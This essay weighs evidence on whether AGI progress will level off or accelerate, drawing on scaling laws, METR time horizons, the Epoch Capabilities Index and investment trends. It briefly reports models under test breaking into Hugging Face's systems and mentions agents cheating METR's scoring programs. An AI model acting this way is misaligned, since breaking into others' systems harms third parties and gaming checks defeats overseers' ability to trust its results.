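# Will AGI Development Level Off or Accelerate? The Technical, Financial and Geopolitical Evidence

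## What levelling off and accelerating would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches skilled humans at most cognitive work. The details of the definition vary enough that people now disagree about whether AGI already exists. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI and left users to judge for themselves, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

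AI systems have improved quickly for several years, and the larger dispute is about what comes next. Progress could level off at an intermediate stage, where AI does a lot of clearly specified work under supervision but cannot replace skilled people in most cognitive work. It could also continue at its recent pace, or speed up as AI systems take over more of the work of improving AI.

### How developers make a frontier model

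The frontier is the set of most capable AI systems at a given time, released or not. Today these are mostly large language models, networks with billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) that take in text and produce text. Developers train them in two main phases. This account follows 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from a careers organisation that urges its readers to work on AI risk.

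In pretraining, the developer gives the network text with a gap in it, and the network predicts what fills the gap. A program compares the prediction with the real text, scores it, and adjusts the parameters slightly in a way that should improve the score. Trillions of repetitions produce a base model, which holds a lot of knowledge but answers erratically.

Reinforcement learning then shapes what the model does with that knowledge. In its older form, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In the form that became popular in 2024, the developer instead sets a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics exercise, and has the model write out its reasoning. If the final answer is right, training makes similar reasoning more likely. OpenAI used this method to turn its model GPT-4o into o1, which scored 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set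 of science questions that most non-experts get wrong even with half an hour of access to Google. The earlier GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing.

Developers also improve a trained model's results by letting it work longer on each question and by adding software that gives it memory and tools. A model that uses such software to carry out a long chain of steps towards a goal is called an agent.

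Progress depends on compute, algorithms and data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency rises when better methods reach the same capability with less compute, and multiplying the two gives effective compute. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), estimates that compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, investment in hardware by about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by about 3. Effective compute would therefore grow 11.25 times a year, which the report rounds down to ten. This estimate is uncertain, as the report also cites work that puts the algorithmic gain at six times a year, which would raise the total to 22.5.

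Data looked like the scarcest input because the internet holds a limited amount of text. Reinforcement learning eases the shortage in some fields. In mathematics, for example, a developer can have a model attempt 100,000 problems, keep the correct solutions, and train the next model on them. Answers to business strategy questions can't be checked as quickly, so training takes longer and uses more compute. Much of the argument about a plateau depends on this difference between fields.

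### Stages on the way to AGI

People who talk about stages of AI development usually refer to one of two schemes. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks systems by how well they perform compared with skilled adults, and separately by how wide a range of tasks they cover. OpenAI's scheme, which it shared with staff in July 2024, sorts systems by the kind of thing they do. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gave the wording from a document that Bloomberg had reproduced. The two columns below use the same numbers, but the levels do not correspond.

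| Level | Morris and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emerging: equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Chatbots: conversational language |
| 2 | Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Reasoners: human-level problem-solving |
| 3 | Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Agents: systems that can take actions |
| 4 | Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Innovators: AI that can aid in invention |
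| 5 | Superhuman: better than every human | Organizations: AI that can do an organisation's work |

Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold as superhuman, but only as a narrow system, because all it does is predict the shapes of proteins. A general system reaches a level only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of September 2023 were therefore at Level 1, although they already wrote short essays and simple code at Level 2. Morris and colleagues think that "Competent" best fits most older ideas of AGI. OpenAI's charter, which refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, fits "Exceptional" better. People who use different definitions can therefore disagree about whether a system is AGI even when they agree on what it can do.

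Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't specify the set of tasks or the share of them that a system must pass. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the researchers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the scheme treats generality as all or nothing, and they proposed five grades of breadth. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), tries to provide a firmer basis by listing the aspects of human cognition that an AGI system should match.

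OpenAI's list is vaguer. Executives placed the company at Level 1 and close to Level 2 in 2024, and Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, pointed out that AGI is not on the list. Quartz described Level 3 as acting for several days on a user's behalf, which gives a rough way to measure it, but Level 4, "aid in invention", has no such measure. Systems also don't reach the levels in order. According to 80,000 Hours, AI had solved open problems in mathematics by the autumn of 2026, which sounds like Level 4. Yet in tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the best models could complete only tasks that take humans up to about three hours at 80% reliability, which is well short of Level 3.

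An intermediate stage might look like a long continuation of what OpenAI already describes. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* observed that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

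80,000 Hours sets out the strongest case against AGI by 2030 as one where AI becomes superb at clearly defined tasks but remains a tool, and people stay the bottleneck. In its example, a software engineer who spends half her time coding uses AI to code ten times as fast. She would finish her whole job a little less than twice as fast, because working out what to build and coordinating with colleagues would take as long as before.

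### Four paths

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Frontier models' scores have been rising by about 15 points a year. Four things could happen to that pace over the next three years.

| Path | Points a year | Gain after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 0 | 0 |
| Slower | 5 | 15 |
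| Steady | 15 | 45 |
| Accelerating | 30 on average (say 15, then 30, then 45) | 90 |

The stalled path is a plateau, in which the rate of improvement falls to near zero and stays there. A single disappointing model release is not a plateau, and neither is slower progress, although people often use the word for both. Nobody knows where AGI would lie on such an index, but if it lay 45 points above today's best model, the steady path would reach it in three years, the accelerating path in two and the slower path in nine, while the stalled path would never reach it.

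Acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate of progress. An index that gains 15 points every year plots as a steep line and reaches a record score each year, but it is not accelerating because the yearly gain stays the same. In the table, the steady and accelerating paths have the same score after the first year, so an observer who saw only the index could not yet tell them apart.

The choice of unit can also mislead. METR measures the length of task that AI can complete. According to 80,000 Hours, that length doubled about every seven months before 2024 and has doubled about every four months since. A plot of task length in hours would curve upwards even if the doubling time had stayed the same. The acceleration is the shortening of the doubling time, which raised the rate from roughly 1.7 doublings a year to 3.

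Genewein and colleagues note that if returns diminish, effective compute may have to grow exponentially to keep capability growing at a steady rate. Each further 15 points on the index would then take about ten times as much effective compute as the previous 15, and a developer whose inputs stopped growing would soon stop improving. 80,000 Hours estimates that if growth in both compute and the research workforce slowed sharply in the early 2030s, two years' worth of progress might take five to seven years. That would be 4 to 6 points a year on the index, close to the slower path.

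In the other direction, the same guide describes a feedback loop in which AI doing AI research makes three to five years of progress in less than one. That would be 45 to 75 points within a year, far more than in the accelerating row. Both figures are one writer's judgement. Genewein and colleagues describe the extreme version as hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows, so that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Friction usually slows real systems long before that, producing an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows where it would set in for automated AI research.

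*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes for planning purposes that there will be no large jumps in capability as long as compute and research effort rise gradually. It assumes no limit on the pace of progress in calendar time, because automated research could make those inputs rise faster. Progress could therefore be smooth relative to the inputs and still feel abrupt.

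### What could push progress either way

Technical barriers, the scale of investment and the conduct of governments are the factors that people usually cite. Each can work in both directions.

A technical barrier would limit progress if reinforcement learning kept working well only where a program can check the answer. Long, ill-defined projects offer little to check, so progress on them could be slow however much a developer spent. But supposed barriers have been overcome before. In late 2024 critics argued that scaling laws, the regularities that link more compute and data to better performance, were ceasing to hold. About a month later OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, and Fortune (2024) concluded that AI had not yet reached the limits the critics described. 80,000 Hours finds that a new driver of progress has arrived every one or two years as an old one faded, though this record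 is too short to extrapolate from with much confidence. Reinforcement learning, the latest driver, took a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and takes most of it now, so the compute spent on it can no longer grow much faster than the total.

AI developers will run out of money if each generation of models costs several times more than the last and customers do not cover the difference. Spending can keep growing if better models earn enough to pay for larger training runs, which in turn produce better models. 80,000 Hours estimates that frontier AI revenue is currently running at about $100 billion a year, and that a training run of the size trends imply for 2028 would cost perhaps $10 billion. A further hundredfold increase in size would cost trillions of dollars.

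Governments can restrict AI development, or they can race one another and invest heavily in it. A war over Taiwan might both slow development and speed it up. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all of the world's leading AI chips, and 80,000 Hours expects that an invasion would destroy most of its factories and halt supply. But the war might also lead states to invest massively in AI to gain an advantage.

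These factors reinforce one another. If models stopped improving at messy, long-running work, companies would finish automating the tasks that AI does well, and revenue would stop growing. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, would catch up with the frontier and squeeze profit margins. Investors would then put in less money, and developers would buy less compute. Algorithmic progress would slow too, because researchers test new algorithms on the same chips. A technical setback that might have been temporary could therefore become a long one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists a technical plateau, compute bottlenecks, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation as conditions that could bring another "AI winter", or dormant period for the field.

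Advances in AI can also slow further development, because more capable models can give companies more reason to pause work for security. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that OpenAI paused some reinforcement-learning work to strengthen its security after models it was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

### Capability, deployment and economic effect

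Sarma and colleagues separate three events that forecasts often treat as one. A capability exists once some system has it, perhaps only inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people use it widely in products and workflows. Economic and social effects come when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. The gaps between these events can last decades. Productivity rose across American manufacturing only two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. But software spreads over the internet, so the gaps can also be short, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

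Whether AI levels off or accelerates is a question about capability. Morris and colleagues also define their levels by capability, because deployment brings in legal and social hurdles unrelated to what a system can do. A plateau in capability could therefore coincide with large economic change. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, even if the frontier did not advance.

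Usefulness can also rise sharply when capability has improved only slightly. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task about one time in eight, but at 99% it succeeds about four times in five. Deployment affects the pace of development mainly through the revenue it brings in.

### The kinds of evidence

Capability measurements can show whether the rate of improvement has changed so far, at least on tasks that testers know how to score, but not why. Training experiments can help explain the cause, because researchers can vary the compute, data or method and see whether a particular barrier limits progress, though usually on models much smaller than the most advanced ones. The most direct evidence of AI doing AI research comes from observation inside the laboratories, but companies with a stake in the answer supply most of it.

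Researchers use growth models to estimate how strong the feedback from automated research would have to be for progress to speed up by itself, but the results are only as reliable as the models' assumptions. Company accounts and infrastructure plans indicate how long spending can keep rising. Export controls, pauses and laws are attempts to change the pace of development, but judging their effect requires some guesswork about what would have happened without them. Earlier technologies show that both plateaus and accelerations occur, but not how closely AI resembles those technologies. Forecasts and scenario studies, such as the OECD's four scenarios, collect informed opinion about the future, but Sarma and colleagues point out that there are no resolved forecasts of AGI against which to check anyone's record.

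## What capability measurements show about the pace

A typical AI benchmark is informative for only a year or two. At first every model fails it, and later the best models get nearly everything right, so the scores distinguish models only in between. Tracking progress for longer requires either combining many tests into one scale, as Epoch AI does in its Capabilities Index (ECI), or using a measure with no maximum, as METR does when it measures tasks in hours of human work.

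### The Epoch Capabilities Index

In the spring of 2026 the ECI drew on 37 benchmarks, according to Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Most models have taken only some of them, so Epoch AI can't simply average the scores: a model that had sat only the hard tests would look weak. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the formula for a companion index made of mathematics questions. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is

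σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets the question right half the time. Fitting the formula to thousands of answers gives every model an ability score, even if two models were tested on few of the same questions.

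Ability has no natural unit, so Epoch AI defines its scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. One point is a twentieth of the gap between them. According to *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the writer Ramez Naam, a difference of about five points corresponded to a doubling in the length of task that a model completes at 80% success, among the models METR had tested.

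Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, found that the frontier score on the ECI rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The new rate was about 15 points a year, so the old one was about 8. The pace has hardly changed since. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That is 16 points more than GPT-5 scored 13 months earlier, a rise of just under 15 points a year. Scores on OpenAI's internal version of the index have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT.

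Epoch AI tested the 2024 break more formally in April 2026, using four series: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to the earlier data in each series, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, and compared their errors in predicting the following six months. On the first three series, a single straight line did badly. Two lines described the data best, one for older models and one for the "reasoning" models that began with o1 in 2024. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

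WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It allows a model five attempts at submitting code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions that recent training has targeted. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break with any confidence. On the other three series, several curves that keep bending upwards predicted almost as well as the pair of lines. The data up to April 2026 therefore show that progress sped up, but not whether it sped up once or was still speeding up.

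### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a clear goal that a program can check. For most of them METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the task as fast as they can, and it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts every task several times (six in the current procedure), and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring program. Finally METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures:

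P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

In this formula, t is the time the task takes a person and β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. The 80% horizon is shorter, at h divided by 4^(1/β). If β is 0.6, for example, it is about a tenth of h. METR estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Its 80% horizon is about four hours on the chart that Naam reproduces.

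METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The people METR times are new to each task, as a new hire or freelancer would be, so someone who knew the project might need far less than two hours. The agent also doesn't succeed half the time on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

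Another criticism concerns the logistic curve. *How to game the METR plot* argues that once METR assumes this shape, a new model that solves one more task than the last is almost certain to land on the exponential trend. The objection is partly valid where there are few long tasks, and it helps explain why the line looks so smooth. It explains less of the slope, which also depends on how often better models come out.

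*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to test how much uncertainty about human completion times affects the results. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, although some tasks had few successful human attempts and others had none. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong, but this bias remains untested.

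### How much the choice of period matters

The growth rate depends heavily on where the fitted line begins. METR's results file held 26 models up to April 2026. Dror Poleg notes beside his chart of the data that the doubling time is about 188 days for the whole series, which starts with models from 2019, and about 129 days for models since 2023. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gave 89 days for models since 2024, though a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. The latest figure, from November 2026, is 3.6 months. The table below applies each doubling time to a model that can finish a task of one 40-hour working week.

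| Doubling time | Models fitted | Growth in a year | Task length a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 188 days | 2019 to April 2026 | 3.8 times | just under 4 weeks |
| 129 days | 2023 to April 2026 | 7.1 times | 7 weeks |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 10 times | 10 weeks |
| 89 days | 2024 to January 2026 | 17 times | 17 weeks |

The same measurements can therefore support a prediction of about one month's work or about four months' work. Ajeya Cotra of METR faced this uncertainty when she made a forecast in early 2026. The trend since 2019 implied a 50% horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median guess to 24 hours in case the faster recent pace was the better guide. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

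### Why the instrument ran out, and what replaced it

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. The longest took 30 hours, according to Todd. When a model solves nearly all the short tasks and there are few long ones, one or two extra successes can shift the estimate a lot. A flat or jumpy line at the top of METR's chart would therefore reflect the task collection more than the models' abilities. When METR added Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. In June it described its own figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

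Longer tasks are expensive to add. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

METR published an extended task suite on 20 November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evaluations of public models on it. The suite includes tasks far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relayed MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a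 person about a working week and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. The human completion times for many of the longest tasks are estimates, so the horizon deserves the same caution as before.

The result fits a steady pace. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February, a doubling every four months would have put the frontier at 40 hours in September, when Astra came out. Earlier in the year, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. METR's November figure, a doubling every 3.6 months, is still tenfold growth a year, so it shows no sign of that slowdown yet.

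### Apparent plateaus and apparent leaps

The formula behind the ECI also shows why a chart of a single benchmark misleads. Suppose a model family's ability rises by one unit every quarter, and the questions on a test are all about equally hard. As ability rises from three units below the questions' difficulty to three units above it, the scores are 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Someone who saw only the scores would report an acceleration followed by a plateau, even though ability rose at a steady rate.

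Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, followed this whole curve in just over a year. The best model solved about 5% of the problems when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Scores can now only stay flat, however good models become at mathematics. Epoch AI had also corrected the benchmark in June, after finding errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Such errors can produce a false plateau well below 100%, because a model gets no credit for a right answer when the answer key is wrong. Because of the corrections, the 5% and 97.6% scores come from slightly different tests.

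Capability measurements can also exaggerate the pace, as scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. The test consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best model scored 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in late July. Six weeks later, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation published two scores for Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in view. A chart that joined the July score to the higher Astra score would show a rise of about 70 points, but more than half of it would come from the change of harness.

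The higher score reflects a real benefit to people who use Astra with such tools, but only the lower one is comparable with earlier scores in the series. METR's horizons have a milder version of this problem, because METR chooses and adjusts the harness for each model to bring out its best performance. Part of the growth in horizons may therefore reflect better harnesses.

### Did the trend break again in 2026?

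Claude Mythos Preview appeared two months after Opus 4.6, but Todd read Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as showing about six months of progress. Outside estimates put the model at about 161 or slightly less on Epoch AI's scale, roughly in line with the existing trend. Todd's best guess was that the results differed because Anthropic's index gave more weight to coding by agents. A reader replied that both charts came from the same Anthropic data and differed only in how the scores were converted.

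Anthropic's calculations show how much a single model can affect the estimated pace. When Anthropic placed a break in the trend at Claude Opus 4.5, the estimated rate rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. When it placed the break at Opus 4.6, which came less than three months later, the rate rose from 15.7 to 67.4. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored in line with the earlier trend. A one-time jump would produce this pattern, but the result is weak evidence of a return to the old rate because Mythos is probably much larger than the Opus models.

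Todd considered four explanations for the jump. It could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up on tests where it had lagged. Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which it couldn't repeat every few months. Models might be learning general planning and error-correction skills, so an agent that can handle tasks lasting several weeks could soon handle tasks lasting several months. Or AI might already have been speeding up Anthropic's researchers enough to show in the results. He thought a fluke or extra compute was most plausible. Another reader doubted the argument from general skills, because a junior programmer who can build a feature in a few weeks can't automatically direct a large project for years.

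Todd also said in advance that if Mythos had really jumped ahead, its 80% horizon should be around six hours. It is about four hours on Naam's chart, but the difference is well within the range of error that ErnestScribbler found, so the result settled little.

The average rate of progress over time distinguishes a one-time jump in capability from a lasting speedup. If scores normally rise 15 points a year, making six months of progress in two months would put a model 5 points above the trend. If the old rate then resumed, the average rate measured from just before the jump would be 25 points a year after six months, 20 after one year and 17.5 after two. If the rate instead doubled permanently, the average would be 30 over all three periods. The public ECI frontier rose by just under 15 points a year between GPT-5 and Astra, which looks like neither pattern.

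Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that released models alone could suggest a step at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate, but argues that better, unreleased models rule this out. METR, which examined Anthropic's data in the autumn, had scores for three internal models that were better than any public model's, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, with unreleased models included, Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic had earlier reported a figure of 1.7.

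A 5-point step halfway through that year would produce a ratio of only about 1.3 to 1.5, depending on how one fits the line. METR's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the step alone explains Anthropic's data poorly, though the top of its range just reaches the interval. Faster progress at one company also doesn't mean the frontier is moving faster. Naam points out that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with competitors, and he cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR acknowledges that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders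 can't weigh these possibilities properly.

An acceleration in unreleased models will eventually show up in public measurements, however, unless companies hold models back for longer and longer. If they always release a model three months after finishing it, public scores rise at the same rate as internal ones, three months later. If Anthropic's internal models were the start of a faster trend for the whole field, the ECI should begin to climb noticeably faster than 15 points a year during 2027.

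Hacking may already be an exception. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the newest models ran ahead of the earlier trend on the institute's own series of cybersecurity tasks. But the institute estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, which is close to the other estimates. One skill can improve rapidly while the overall pace stays steady, just as Astra set a record of 170 on Lee's mathematics version of the ECI while trailing Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167.

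### What a rising line can settle

Comparing rates assumes that a point on the index, or a doubling of the horizon, is the same amount of progress wherever it occurs. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has this property. Unlike a thermometer, which has equal steps, a benchmark can usually show only that one model is better than another, not by how much. On this view, a claim of acceleration depends partly on the choice of scale, and a different scale could turn the curve into a straight line. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has since proposed another measure, the perplexity of its base models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it avoids the need to choose tasks, but it does not show how much a given improvement is worth.

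The objection about scale gives much less support to the idea that AI has already levelled off. New models still beat older ones on tests that neither has saturated, and changing the scale would not change which model scores higher. The public series through November 2026 rule out a plateau in the skills they measure, but they are weaker evidence on whether the rise is steady or accelerating.

For most of those skills, a program can check the answer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use and found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed widely. METR expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The agents METR tested also did much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2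 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Naam finds a similar gap in the data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI.

This matters for the intermediate stage, because AI could stall at work that needs judgement while the ECI and the time horizon kept rising. METR's November suite is meant to cover such work. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reported that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Like a perfect score on FrontierMath, a result of zero doesn't show how fast models are improving.

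## What training experiments show about technical barriers

### Scaling laws

Since about 2020, researchers have been able to predict how much better a language model gets at predicting text when they train it with more compute. The best-known formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), for which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the results with

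L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next.

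The team estimated E at 1.69, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with ten times as much compute minimizes loss by multiplying the parameters by about 2.8 and the text by about 3.5. Each penalty then falls by about 30%, and so does the reducible loss (L minus E). The next tenfold increase removes about 30% of what is left. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute.

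People call this the Chinchilla formula, after a model trained to test it. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It beat a model four times its size that was trained with the same compute on much less text. Chinchilla's loss is about 1.94 according to the formula, and ten times the compute would lower it only to about 1.86, because most of the loss is E.

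*Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), by Besiroglu and colleagues, reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper and found that the published numbers fitted it poorly. Its own fit put α at about 0.35 and β at about 0.37, which means that ten times the compute removes about 34% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 50 times the compute. In both versions of the formula, returns diminish at a constant rate from the beginning, with no point at which the gains stop. The formula can still fail outside the range that researchers have tested, and Genewein and colleagues cite cases where simple scaling laws broke down.

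Loss is also only an indirect measure of capability. Most tokens in a mathematical proof are routine, and only a few express the key idea. If a proof has 1,000 tokens and a better model raises the probability of the one decisive token from 1% to 50%, the average loss falls by only 0.004, yet the model may now find the proof. Lewis compares prediction loss with reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it. The scaling law therefore predicts the next model's loss quite well, but not what that model will be able to do.

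### The supply of text

The formula assumes that a developer can always find more text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for models' ability to learn from the same text several times. The 90% range was 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If training runs kept growing at the usual pace, one would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. The date comes sooner if developers train small models on more text than is optimal under the formula, which they often do because small models are cheaper to run. The paper's 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026.

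Running out of text would not stop progress at once, because developers could still reduce the penalty for limited model size by making models larger. The original Chinchilla numbers also suggest that most of the possible gain from more text comes before the text runs out. With those numbers, the data penalty is about 0.04 for a model trained on 300 trillion tokens, compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla itself. This is only a rough guide, because the calculation assumes hundreds of times more text than the original experiments used.

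Developers can also train models on text written by other models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) tested an extreme version of this, in which each generation of a model trained mainly on the previous generation's output. Rare words and ideas disappeared first, and eventually the models produced nonsense. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) replied that developers keep their old data. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues added the generated text to the human text instead of replacing it, the models stopped getting worse.

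Microsoft's phi-4, a small model from late 2024, showed that training on model-generated text can help. About 40% of its training mix was synthetic, and GPT-4o produced much of that text. According to its technical report, phi-4 beat GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. A model can outperform the one that generated its training text because the developer selects and checks that text.

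Genewein and colleagues think the data that models generate during reinforcement learning may let developers overcome the shortage of human text relatively smoothly. That is plausible for mathematics and code, but the supply of human text still matters in fields where a model's attempts are hard to check.

### The "wall" of late 2024

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that larger pretraining runs were disappointing the companies that had paid for them. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collected the evidence. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late. Anthropic then removed from its website the promise to release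 Claude 3.5 Opus "later this year".

Critics of the industry took this as confirmation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the idea of scaling language models up to AGI "just a fantasy", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence’s meteoric rise beginning to slow?*. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, said that the "bigger is better" approach was bound to reach a limit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that there was no wall but did not explain why.

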